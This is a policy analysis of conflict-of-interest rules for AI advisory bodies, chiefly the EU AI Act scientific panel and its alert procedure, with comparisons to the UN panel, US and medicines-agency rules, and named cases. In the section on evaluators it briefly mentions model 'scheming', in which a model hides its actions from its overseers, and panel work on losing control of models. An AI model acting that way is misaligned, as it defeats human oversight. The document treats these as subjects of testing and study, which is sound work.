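The EU panel advises the AI Office and national authorities, mainly on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. According to the European Commission, its work includes advising on how to test and classify models and warning the AI Office about systemic risks. These are risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as help with making biological weapons. The advice has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the AI Office became able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

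The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. A majority of the panel's members must approve an alert, which means 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to process it. The office can close the alert or act on it, for example by demanding documents, evaluating the model or asking the company to restrict it.

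One member with a conflict of interest has little influence over a vote that needs 31 supporters, but small teams do much of the panel's work, and there a tie to the company involved could matter a great deal. For each task, the Commission consults the chair and may appoint a rapporteur to lead the work and two contributors. With the backing of a third of the panel, the rapporteur can ask the AI Office to demand documents from a provider, and only the rapporteur and contributors may see them. The Commission can also appoint a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf, which could carry the same risk.

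The regulation requires a majority of all panel members to issue an alert, not just a majority of those who vote, so each recusal helps the developer as much as a vote against the alert. If eight of the 60 members recuse themselves because they have ties to the developer, the alert still needs 31 votes from the remaining 52, or about 60 per cent of them. This is a reason to keep people with many company ties off the panel rather than rely on recusal.

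### How the Commission chose the members

Applications for the scientific panel closed on 14 September 2025. Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, expertise in at least one listed area and independence from providers. Hundreds of people applied, according to Kai Zenner's opinion article in Tech Policy Press, *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025). Zenner advises Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, and worked on the AI Act negotiations.

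At least 48 of the 60 members also had to be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of those countries was to have one to three members, or none if it had no suitable applicant. The final list has 49 such members, including at least one from every EU country. Zenner had doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert in the most advanced AI, and wanted the Commission to use the exception that applied when a quota would leave gaps in expertise.

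The quotas also make conflicts harder to avoid. Many of the organisations that test advanced models are in the United States or Britain, but at most 12 members could be citizens of countries outside the group. If an evaluation specialist has a conflict, the Commission can't choose a replacement on expertise alone, because that person must also fit the quotas.

Members serve for two years and can be reappointed. They recommend a chair and vice-chair from among themselves, and the Commission makes the appointments. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The chair's interests deserve particular attention because the Commission consults the chair about who should do each task.

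### Who assesses conflicts, and what they can do

Article 68 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to set up systems to "actively manage and prevent" potential conflicts of interest, according to the text in *AI Act Documents* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. It also forbids panel members to take instructions from anyone about their work on the panel. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly run the panel's secretariat, which identifies and manages conflicts.

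If officials find a conflict, they can reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions. Under its call for applicants, the European Commission may exclude a member from certain meetings or from activities such as drafting opinions. It may also require the member to abstain from discussing an agenda item, voting on it, or both.

That wording would let a member with a conflict of interest discuss a model and be excluded only from the vote. After the Hopveus judgment, this would be risky in a case about one company's model. Without changing the regulation, the AI Office could exclude such members from both the discussion and the vote, as the European Medicines Agency now does.

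The public can see the experts' CVs and declarations, the panel's rules of procedure and most of its opinions. The regulation does not require the secretariat to publish the restrictions it imposes or its reasons for finding that a declared interest is harmless. An outsider could therefore learn that a panel member has a tie to a company, but might not learn whether that member took part in the panel's work on the company's model. The medicines agency publishes such restrictions in its minutes.

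The Commission may dismiss an expert who no longer meets the requirements on independence or confidentiality, or who fails to declare an interest. It can fill the seat from a reserve list of qualified applicants. The regulation requires a reason for dismissal, so members are better protected than American advisers who serve at an official's pleasure. However, the call adds a vaguer ground, that a member can no longer contribute effectively. The Commission can also decline to renew a member's term, which gives a member who wants a second term some reason to stay on good terms with it.

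### Which contracts count

The call for applicants states the main independence rule more strictly than the regulation does. Under the regulation, an expert may not work for a provider as an employee or have a contractual relationship with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The call bars any contractual relationship with a provider. Its rule also takes effect on the day a person applies, while the regulation covers only the term of office.

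The call would exclude almost everyone if read literally, because a paid chatbot subscription is a contract with a provider, and so is a licence for office software from a company that also sells AI. The Act's definition of a provider covers even a start-up with one medical AI product. The Commission presumably did not mean to exclude people over their software subscriptions, so the regulation's wording is more sensible. Unlike the call, the regulation is also binding law.

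But the regulation's wording is less predictable, because officials have to decide whether each contract could affect someone's judgment. The table compares the two versions using invented cases.

| The expert's situation | Call for applicants | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Works for an AI company | Barred | Barred |
| Consults for an AI company for a fee | Barred | Almost certainly barred |
| Pays for a chatbot | Barred if read literally | Allowed |
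| Signed an AI company's confidentiality agreement to test a model early | Barred if read literally | Depends on the terms |
| Works for a laboratory that has a contract with an AI company | Not clearly barred | Not clearly barred |
| Owns an AI company's shares | Not barred, but must declare a large holding | Not barred, but must declare an interest that could compromise independence |
| Left an AI company shortly before applying | Not barred, but must declare the job | Not barred, but must declare a relevant interest |

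Neither version has a cooling-off period like the European Medicines Agency's. A researcher who left an AI company the day before applying would have been eligible, although officials could still have rejected her after reading her declaration.

The omission of shares is odder. A panel member could own a million euros of shares in a company whose model the panel is reviewing without breaking the contract rule, but a small consulting contract with that company might break it. Officials can treat the shares as a conflict, but no published rule sets a value at which they must.

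The Commission pays members only when they serve as rapporteur or contributor on a task that the AI Office requested, so they are not paid for preparing an alert on their own initiative. Nearly all members therefore need another job, and the contract rule restricts which jobs they can have.

### The members' jobs and ties

According to the European Commission, most of the 60 experts work in academia, and the rest work in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. The Commission publishes their biographies and declarations in one file, but its page gives no totals for each kind of interest.

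Totals would be useful but would need careful interpretation, because the form covers opinions as well as financial ties and leaves out amounts. A panel on which 50 members answered "yes" to at least one question could have fewer serious conflicts than one on which ten did. Separate totals for current company funding, shareholdings and past employment would give the public much more information.

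The members' publicly known roles show how varied their ties are. Ten panel members are affiliated with ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers. This affiliation is weak evidence about their independence from companies, because researchers in the same network can have very different funding. The table lists some members whose jobs raise more specific questions about independence. None of these jobs shows that a member broke a rule or gave biased advice.

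| Member | Position | Question for the conflict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Marius Hobbhahn | Chief executive of Apollo Research | His organisation tests models with the companies that make them |
| Hjalmar Wijk | Chief scientist of METR | His organisation has access agreements with AI companies |
| Mantas Mazeika | Research scientist at the Center for AI Safety | His employer studies AI risk, so his work may involve a firm view on it |
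| Alessandro Abate | Oxford professor | He also advises the AI Office directly |
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor, co-president of LawZero and co-chair of the UN panel | LawZero could become a provider if it released an AI system |
| Miles Brundage | Policy researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2024 | The job falls within the form's five-year look-back period |

The Center for AI Safety announced the appointment of one of its researchers in *Research Scientist Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026). Unlike a company the panel might investigate, a group that studies AI risk does not gain or lose sales when the AI Office classifies a model. It can have strong views, and a donor might expect it to hold them, but the National Academies would treat those views as a matter of balance rather than a conflict of interest.

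Alessandro Abate has a tie to the regulator itself. The Brussels Times reported that the AI Office had appointed him as its Lead Scientific Adviser, and his name was still on the panel's list in November 2026. The contract rule covers only ties to providers, so it does not prevent this. But the panel's alerts are supposed to reach the AI Office from outside, and some may imply that the office has been too slow. The concern resembles the one the EPA raised about scientists who held its grants. It is fairly mild when it involves only one member in 60, and keeping him away from alerts that criticise the office's work could address it.

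LawZero is a non-profit that Bengio founded to develop safer AI. The Act's definition of a provider covers non-profits and systems offered free of charge, so releasing a product on the EU market could make LawZero a provider. Bengio might then have to leave either LawZero or the panel. Exemptions for research and for some open-source systems might apply, but a safety organisation could quite possibly fall under a rule aimed at companies like OpenAI.

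### Members who work for evaluators

The contract rule is hardest to apply to organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Two of them, Apollo Research and METR, have senior staff on the panel. Apollo specialises in testing for "scheming", in which a model hides its actions from the people meant to control it. Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, a profile of Apollo's chief executive, describes pre-release evaluations and joint research with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others. METR's *Hjalmar Wijk* describes Wijk's work there as finding out which abilities could pose catastrophic risks and need testing.

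These relationships became closer in the months after the panel was appointed. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

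An access agreement between METR and Anthropic does not by itself put METR's chief scientist in a contractual relationship with Anthropic, because his own contract is with METR. The rule covers the expert's own contracts, so on its plain wording he can serve. The same applies to Hobbhahn, even if he signed an agreement with OpenAI on Apollo's behalf. The answer could change if an expert personally signed a company's terms, such as a confidentiality agreement in return for access. One of the six METR staff at Anthropic might well have to sign such terms.

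This reading follows the text but leads to strange results. A university lecturer paid 500 euros to test a chatbot for a company could lose her place, while the head of an organisation with a large contract for the same work could keep his, although he probably has more to lose if the company ends the relationship. Officials can correct for this by applying the wider test, which covers any interest that people may reasonably see as compromising. The autumn agreements might also require the members concerned to update their declarations.

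Payment may create a conflict of interest. Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly, and that evaluation should grow into a working industry like those in older fields. This is reasonable, since skilled testing is expensive. But financial auditors are also paid by the companies they audit, and governments regulate that relationship heavily.

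An evaluator that takes no money from a company still depends on it for access. An October 2026 post on Apollo Research's blog argues that embedded evaluators need persistent and deep access to check a developer's claims about scheming. If that is right, a company can harm an evaluator by withdrawing access. The terms Anthropic and OpenAI announced protect what evaluators publish, but a panel member might still hesitate to vote for an alert about a company that her colleagues depend on.

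Evaluators can also benefit from stricter rules. If the AI Office requires more outside testing, they will have more work. Apollo also builds Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents for companies, and stricter rules on monitoring could increase demand for it. An evaluator on the panel could therefore have a reason to be gentle with a particular company and another to favour strict rules for the whole industry. If Watcher is an AI system and Apollo sells it in the EU, Apollo could also count as a provider, and its chief executive would then fall under the bar on employees.

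Excluding evaluators would still deprive the panel of relevant expertise. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. Few academics have tested unreleased models for such behaviour. A narrower rule would let evaluators contribute to general meetings like the October one but keep them off the three-person team for any model their own organisation has tested.

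Access to confidential documents is a separate reason for caution, because a rapporteur could read one developer's secrets while her colleagues work inside a competitor. She must promise to use the documents only for the task and explain how she will protect them, and the AI Office can refuse access if it sees a security risk. These safeguards address leaks but do less to keep her from using what she remembers when her organisation later plans its tests.

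### Why industry sits in the Advisory Forum

The AI Act gives companies a place in a second body, the Advisory Forum. It has 174 members from academia, civil society and industry, including small firms, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity and fundamental rights agencies have permanent roles, as do standards bodies. The forum advises on subjects including technical standards and practical problems with applying the law. It held its second meeting on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

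Because the forum and the panel are separate, the AI Office can draw on industry knowledge without letting companies help decide whether to issue an alert about their own models. A company can explain in the forum why a standard would be expensive or unworkable, and everyone there knows it has an interest in the outcome. The panel can then give technical advice without negotiating with the companies concerned.

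The Commission could have distinguished the two bodies more clearly. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes both as sources of independent expertise. That description fits the panel, whose members cannot work for providers, but it is misleading for the forum, which includes company members. The forum is useful because its members speak for different interests, and the Commission would do better to present it that way.

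The panel and the forum are not fully separate. The University of Tübingen announced in *Michèle Finck and the CZS Institute for AI and Law* (2026) that Finck had joined the panel and that an institute at the same university had joined the forum, where her colleague Kristof Meding represents it. This is harmless for a university with no product to sell. It would be more troubling if a company in the forum funded a panel member's research, and the panel's published declarations should make that fairly easy to check.

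### Eliminating ties or tolerating some

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) wanted stricter conflict-of-interest rules than the Commission applied when it appointed the panel. In 2024 it called for conflicts to be eliminated, arguing that AI providers had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. It thought the Commission could easily find enough impartial experts, because the EU and its member states already fund excellent academics.

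The argument about indirect influence is a good one, because a bar on employees and contractors does not cover a professor whose students hold company fellowships or whose institute depends on a company's donations. But the letter also quotes Jonathan Kanter, then the top US competition official, who said it was "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert" in many fields. If he was right, it would be difficult to fill 60 seats with neutral experts, especially with at least one from nearly every European country. Public funding helps, but many academics have both public grants and company money.

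Zenner took a more relaxed view in Tech Policy Press. He wrote that the best people in AI often have ties to industry through research grants, policy work or contracts to test models for weaknesses. He argued that this need not be a problem if the panel includes enough people without such ties and is impartial as a group. He particularly wanted it to include independent evaluators, because they have found out what models can do and do not work for the companies that build them.

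His argument is persuasive for general advice, where members with different interests can correct one another, but weaker for the small teams. Suppose 12 of the 60 members had ties to a particular company. If the Commission picked three people at random for a task, the chance that at least one had a tie would be 49 per cent, and the chance that two or three did would be 10 per cent. The real risk could be higher, since the people best qualified to assess a company's model are often those who have worked with it. Officials can lower the risk by checking ties before each appointment, as the regulation requires.

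Zenner's view also conflicts with the rules the Commission had already published. The call bars contractual relationships with providers, and a personal contract to probe a company's model is one. The Commission took a middle position, excluding people with direct contracts but accepting people from organisations that work closely with AI companies.

That compromise is defensible, provided the AI Office uses its power to restrict members. The AI Act requires officials to manage conflicts as well as prevent them, which implies that some will remain. It is too early to judge how strictly the office applies the rules, because the panel held its second regular meeting, and its first in person, only on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

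### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution in 2025. The panel gives governments assessments of the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks, and it has no power over companies. Early drafts of the resolution only encouraged panel members to disclose conflicts of interest, but the final text requires them to.

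The UN Secretary-General proposed 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, and member states appointed them to the panel. Governments therefore had the final say over who would assess a technology that many of them want to promote. Ukraine objected to a Russian nominee. Disclosing shares and consultancies would not help much in a dispute like that, because a person with no financial interests can still depend on a government.

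The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists members from academia, civil society, governments, international organisations, the technical community and the private sector. The co-chairs are Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Members serve in a personal capacity, but if a member works for a company, that company still has an interest in the panel's conclusions. The EU would have excluded that member from its own panel if the company was a provider.

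Company members are less worrying on the UN panel than they would be on the EU's. The UN panel's report cannot trigger an investigation, and a single company gains little from one sentence in it. Company members may also know details of how companies build and test models that outsiders have to guess. But governments may use the report when they write laws, and a member can influence it by arguing for one study over another. Recusal would work poorly, as with the Commission's AI envoy, because the subject is so broad.

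Researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised the panel's preliminary report soon after it came out. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the report named the panel's donors but did not give the amounts or conditions of their funding, or include declarations of members' interests. The donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. The researchers stressed that this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

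Tucker and colleagues also argued that the panel relied heavily on evidence from AI developers and people close to them, despite its own warning that developers often assess the safety of their own systems. Some reliance is unavoidable because developers have the best access to their models, but it makes members' interests more relevant, since the panel must decide how far to trust a company's figures. The report noted that "no member endorses every point" but did not identify who disagreed about what, so readers cannot compare members' positions with their ties.

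The larger gap concerns what happens after a member discloses an interest. The critics found no explanation, in the report or the documents on the panel's organisation, of how the UN manages members' interests. The public therefore cannot tell whether a member disclosed a job at an AI company to UN officials, or whether those officials restricted that member's role.

| | EU panel | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
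| Members | 60 | 40 |
| Who appoints them | European Commission | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Private sector | Employees of AI providers barred | Included |
| Disclosure of interests | Required and published | Required; none in the preliminary report |
| Who manages conflicts | AI Office and Joint Research Centre | Not explained in the preliminary report |
| Restrictions on members with conflicts | Exclusion from meetings, drafting, discussion or votes | Not explained in the preliminary report |
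| Main work | Helps to enforce the AI Act | Assesses evidence for governments |

Bengio sits on both panels. His declaration of interests to the Commission is public, but any declaration he made to the UN may not be. He and 59 others publish their interests to advise the AI Office, so the UN could reasonably ask the other 39 members of its panel to do the same.

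## The ties AI experts have, and rules that could handle them

After AI experts declare their interests, a regulator has to decide how to handle them. Medicines agencies have long experience with consulting fees and clinical trials. Experts on advanced AI often have other kinds of ties, some of which fit poorly into rules designed for ties with a monetary value and an end date.

### Ties that drug rules do not expect

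Many technology companies pay staff partly in shares, or in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. An employee who leaves usually keeps those she has already earned. If the company is private, she may be unable to sell, because its shares have no public market and the company may restrict transfers. The European Medicines Agency lets an expert start work as soon as she has sold her shares, but this helps only if she can find a buyer. The US exemption for small holdings would not help her either, because it doesn't cover private shares or options.

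Stock options are hard to value. Suppose an adviser can buy 10,000 shares at $5 each and they are now worth $25, a paper gain of $200,000. If the share price doubles to $50, her gain more than doubles, to $450,000. A disclosure form that records only today's value understates what a favourable decision could be worth to her.

AI companies can also support a researcher without paying her, by giving her lab computing credits or letting her use a model before its release. Early access may cost the company almost nothing, so a threshold in dollars would not cover it. But losing that access may leave her unable to publish on the newest models, which could worry her more than losing a fee.

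Paid testing of AI models resembles a clinical trial, but the European Medicines Agency's rules for trial investigators would be hard to apply to it because they depend on which product the investigator worked on. A medicine's active ingredient stays the same for decades, while a developer may replace an AI model within months and reuse much of it in the next one. A restriction that covered only the tested version would soon become pointless, while one that covered everything the developer builds would keep the tester from advising on anything that involves the company.

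Some money reaches researchers indirectly. A philanthropist with shares in an AI company may finance a foundation, which supports the institute that pays the researcher. Section 208 counts the financial interests of her employer but not those of its donors. Her declaration would name the foundation but not show what the philanthropist owns, and she may not know this herself. A regulator could reasonably ask what she knows about her main funder's holdings, but excluding her over them would be harsh, because her work may have no effect on the donor's wealth.

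A job that an adviser expects to take is even harder to declare on a form. Matt Clifford, the architect of the UK's AI strategy, was also the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds research with public money. In 2026 he took a senior role at Anthropic and at first kept the chair. A UK Parliament committee wrote to ask the government whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal. Clifford resigned as chair on 7 September, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026), saying he did not want his new job to become a distraction. His conflict was easy to see because the two roles overlapped, but an adviser who leaves first and joins a developer six months later may never have to declare the new job.

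Many experts have also taken a public position on how dangerous AI is, and some run organisations that exist because of that position. The National Academies would treat such a position as an opinion, to be balanced by appointing people who disagree. But an opinion and a financial interest can favour the same rules. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, thinks many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held". He also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable to cheaper rivals, which safety rules might hold back. An adviser who favours such rules and owns shares in one of these companies may be sincere, but officials can deal with the shares without judging her sincerity.

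Knowing how common these ties are would help regulators set realistic rules. Zenner and the ICCL described industry ties as common but gave no rate. The ICCL cited a 2021 paper by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla that compared Big Tech's funding of academics with Big Tobacco's. That paper is now mainly of historical interest because it predates ChatGPT and the investment that followed. The EU panel's 60 published declarations would allow a more recent count, since all members answered the same questions about the past five years. That count would probably underestimate ties across the field, because the Commission turned away people who worked for providers.

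### When a general rule affects five companies

US law is more lenient about industry-wide rules than about decisions on one company, partly because a rule's effect is usually spread across many firms. That reasoning is weak for advanced AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. If a new testing rule cost the industry $500 million a year, split equally, each of 100 companies would pay $5 million, but each of five would pay $100 million. An adviser with shares in one of the five would have far more at stake than an adviser with shares in one of the 100, even though the rule names no company.

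The details of a rule can also single out companies. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a top category for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Officials could probably list every company in that category before an advisory committee first met. Many open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, come from Chinese companies, and a September Mozilla report cited by Tom's Hardware put them only about four months behind the leading closed American models. Restricting open-weight models would send customers to a few identifiable companies, even though the restriction would apply to a type of technology.

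Two parts of the US rules work badly in such a market. Someone who works for a leading lab could rarely rely on the exemption for outside employment, because most rules she advised on would have a distinct effect on her employer. The appearance test, by contrast, is too lenient, because it would usually not apply to a general standard, even if everyone involved could name the companies the standard would bind.

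An AI regulator could close the second gap by treating each affected developer as a party whenever a matter affects fewer than, say, ten of them. Many experts would then need permission to take part in much of the committee's work. This would be a nuisance, but it would give officials a record of which experts had ties to which developers before any advice was written.

### Ian Hogarth's investments

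In June 2023 the British government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair its Foundation Model Taskforce. The taskforce started with £100 million and later became the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he agreed to measures that included selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

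*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) identifies four of his investments as directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth sold the first three, along with a stake in Faculty that officials considered out of scope. He kept his Stability AI shares but arranged to receive no personal gain from them.

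Hogarth sold his stakes at June 2023 prices, whenever the sale took place. If a stake worth £100,000 that month had risen to £300,000 by the time he sold it, he would have received £100,000. He therefore could not profit from anything that happened after his appointment, including his own decisions. This is easy to arrange when a company's value rises, because the buyer gets a bargain, but if the value had fallen, someone would have had to overpay. The UK government kept more discretion in its terms for Clifford, another of its advisers, by letting the department's top official decide whether Clifford could keep any gain made after his appointment.

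Hogarth also remained a general partner at Plural, a venture capital fund. He agreed to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell companies within the institute's scope, to recuse himself from procurement involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share non-public information. These limits are sensible, but outsiders cannot check what he discussed with his partners. The department also does not list all the investments it considered out of scope. Some could come into scope, because an institute that studies a fast-moving technology may soon take on new subjects. In 2023 the government promised regular checks for this reason.

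The British arrangement still compares well with the waivers for David Sacks. Hogarth gave up his gains from the investments closest to his work, and the public can see which companies those investments were in.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Dan Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security products. The conflict rules for advisers did not apply to him because he was not advising a regulator.

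On 19 July 2024, Pirate Wires (2024), a publication hostile to the bill, argued that Hendrycks could have a significant conflict of interest because Gray Swan's tools seemed suited to the audits the bill would require. Six days later, Gray Swan (2024) stated that it took no position on the bill and would not design products to meet the bill's auditing requirements. It also said Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. California's legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, as Fortune (2024) reported.

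The criticism fairly described a conflict of interest. A security company can gain from a law that makes developers worry more about security, even if it never sells a compliance audit. That does not show that Hendrycks supported the bill for money, and giving up the stake is some evidence that he did not. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which is sympathetic to him, put the AI equity he gave away at about $20 million. Few experts would accept such a loss to keep advising on policy, and a regulator that demanded it would lose many of them.

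Hendrycks also advised Elon Musk's company xAI. He told Time that he held no xAI equity and took a $1 annual salary to avoid conflicts of interest. These terms remove the obvious financial motive but would not satisfy every conflict rule. If he counted as an employee, section 208 would treat xAI's financial interests as his own, whatever his salary. The EU panel's rule would exclude him too.

### The chairs and contractors of the EU code

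The EU's code of practice sets out how providers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, while companies, campaigners and academics commented.

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) barred chairs from having any financial or other interest that might affect their independence. Applicants had to declare direct and indirect interests, and the office said it might publish the declarations of those it appointed. The office's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) described the drafting team as independent, "including absence of financial interests".

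This rule was stricter on shares than the later one for the EU's scientific panel, whose members may own them. The strictness makes sense because the chairs were writing the text that companies would follow. But the role was unpaid and required work every week, with intensive periods, from September 2024 to April 2025. Zenner gave the vice-chairs much of the credit for the code's adoption, citing their practical expertise and the "countless hours" they put in. Asking people to work without pay and without financial interests in the subject favours those whose employers will give them the time, and those employers may have donors or contracts of their own.

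The Commission also hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies, to support the drafting. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, were complaining to the European Ombudsman about both consultancies. Wavestone had agreed to help French companies use Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. The Commission's tender had ruled out conflicting interests that might harm the work. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the groups said the Commission had not responded when they raised the problem in April.

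The AI Office had described the contractors' job as logistical and administrative, including consolidating participants' comments. With hundreds of participants, whoever condenses the comments can affect which points the chairs notice. The commercial ties the groups pointed to are real, but they do not prove that either consultancy slanted its work. A regulator that screens its chairs for financial interests should screen the people who prepare their papers just as carefully.

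### One candidate under three sets of rules

Suppose a university researcher called Varga left Larch, a fictional private AI developer, four years ago. She still owns vested shares worth about $60,000. Her laboratory uses computing credits that Larch gives the university each year. Larch also paid her to test one of its models for dangerous abilities, under a contract that ended 14 months ago. A regulator now wants an advisory committee to assess Larch's newest model and recommend a testing standard for all leading developers.

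The table applies three sets of rules to her. The US column assumes she would be a special government employee, and the medicines column treats Larch like a drug company.

| Varga's tie | US rules | European Medicines Agency's system | EU AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vested private shares | Barred from both tasks without a waiver | Closed to every role until she sells | Not barred; must declare |
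| Computing credits for her laboratory | Probably no financial bar; officials may doubt her impartiality on Larch's model | May be a member; cannot lead on Larch's models | Not clearly barred; must declare |
| Testing contract that ended 14 months ago | Too old for the standard form and for the one-year period in the appearance test | Stays out of work on that model; cannot lead on it or similar ones; cannot chair | Not barred; must declare |

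In the United States, her shares would bar her from working on either the standard or Larch's model, however little they are worth. If she sold them, she could work on the standard, and on the model too if officials were comfortable with the credits. Officials might never learn about the testing contract, because the usual disclosure form covers only the past 12 months. Yet someone Larch recently paid to test its models may find it awkward to criticise the next one. An open-ended question about past work, like the one on the FDA's meeting form, would give her a reason to mention the contract.

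The medicines system would also make her sell first, but it is more specific about what she could do afterwards. She could be an ordinary member but not the chair. The rule is hard to apply to AI because "product" can be read narrowly or broadly. Larch has probably replaced the model she tested, so a narrow reading would leave her free to assess its successor. A broad reading would treat all general-purpose models as alternatives to one another, like medicines for the same condition, and she could not lead the work on any of them.

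The EU panel's rule would let her apply with all three ties, including her $60,000 of shares, although officials could reject her or restrict her work. But if she had accepted Larch's terms for the computing credits in her own name, the call for applicants would bar her, and the regulation might too.

The medicines agency's answer is the most sensible of the three, provided the regulator defines a product as a model and its direct successors. Varga would then stay out of the review of Larch's newest model but could help with the standard. If she could not sell her shares, the regulator could let her promise to give up any gain, as Hogarth did with Stability AI.

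### What each remedy would cost

Making advisers sell their shares removes a clear incentive, but the advisers bear most of the cost. A former employee of a successful lab could lose most of her savings if she has to sell early or at an outdated price. Regulators could reduce the loss by limiting the requirement to shares in developers and their close suppliers, and by accepting a binding promise to give up gains when a sale is impossible.

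A cooling-off period addresses loyalties that remain after an expert sells her stake in a company, but it deprives the regulator of recent knowledge. With a three-year period, an engineer who left a lab in December 2023 would become fully eligible only in December 2026, when few people would still use the models she worked on. A reasonable compromise would be one year for general work and three years for work on the former employer's models. A ban on taking industry jobs after serving would also address conflicts created by expected job offers. It would most affect people early in their careers, and Zenner wanted the EU panel to recruit members in their 20s and 30s because they are the ones shaping frontier AI.

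A cap on tied members keeps more expertise, but officials have to set it for the whole committee rather than for each lab. If a ten-member committee allowed two members with ties to each of five labs, all ten could have ties, and all might dislike the same expensive safety rule. An overall limit of two or three would fit better with the earlier calculation, in which one or two tied members out of five gave the best advice. How much expertise a cap excludes depends on what counts as a tie. If using free computing credits counts as much as owning shares, people with minor ties will fill the places.

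Choosing a chair without company ties limits the regulator's choice for only one position. The chair may know less about how the labs work, but a vice-chair with more practical experience can make up for some of that. The regulator must also make sure that the support staff have no such ties.

A committee that hears company experts as witnesses gets their inside knowledge but draws its own conclusions. The EU code's chairs did something similar when they held workshops for model providers and gave the other participants minutes. The two groups that complained about the consultancies also claimed that the drafting gave big technology companies "structural advantages", which the Commission denied, according to Kroet. Publishing the minutes would make such a dispute easier to settle. A larger problem is that companies choose what to reveal, so somebody on the committee has to know enough to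 notice what they leave out.

Paying advisers would make it easier for them to turn down company work. Paying 20 people £1,000 a day for 40 days a year would cost a regulator £800,000, less than 1 per cent of the British taskforce's initial funding. The fees would not match what AI companies pay, and advisers might become reluctant to annoy the regulator that paid them, a worry the EPA stated about its grant holders. Fees also would not replace computing credits or early access to models. A regulator could offer researchers publicly funded computing time and require developers to give its advisers access to models, so that they would not have to rely on a company's goodwill for either.

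### The 2026 bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals for regulating frontier AI that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations to check developers, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies.

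The bills' published conflict rules mainly cover these outside checkers rather than advisers. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, has the most detailed ones. Verification organisations would need a licence from an under secretary of commerce, who would first have to find them independent of the AI industry. The organisations would report their funding sources and check their own staff and leaders for conflicts. The under secretary would revoke the licence of an organisation that lost its independence.

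The July text also requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, although the developer may pay for the audit. An auditor with one very large client could still fear losing it. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, GAO would report each year on whether the auditors remained independent of the industry.

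Under the July text, expert panels would advise the under secretary on issuing and revoking licences, each covering one or more specific catastrophic risks. The provision on these panels sets no conflict-of-interest rules for members, even though the people who know most about testing for such risks may work for an organisation that wants a licence, or for its competitor. A panel member could help shut their employer's rival out of the market.

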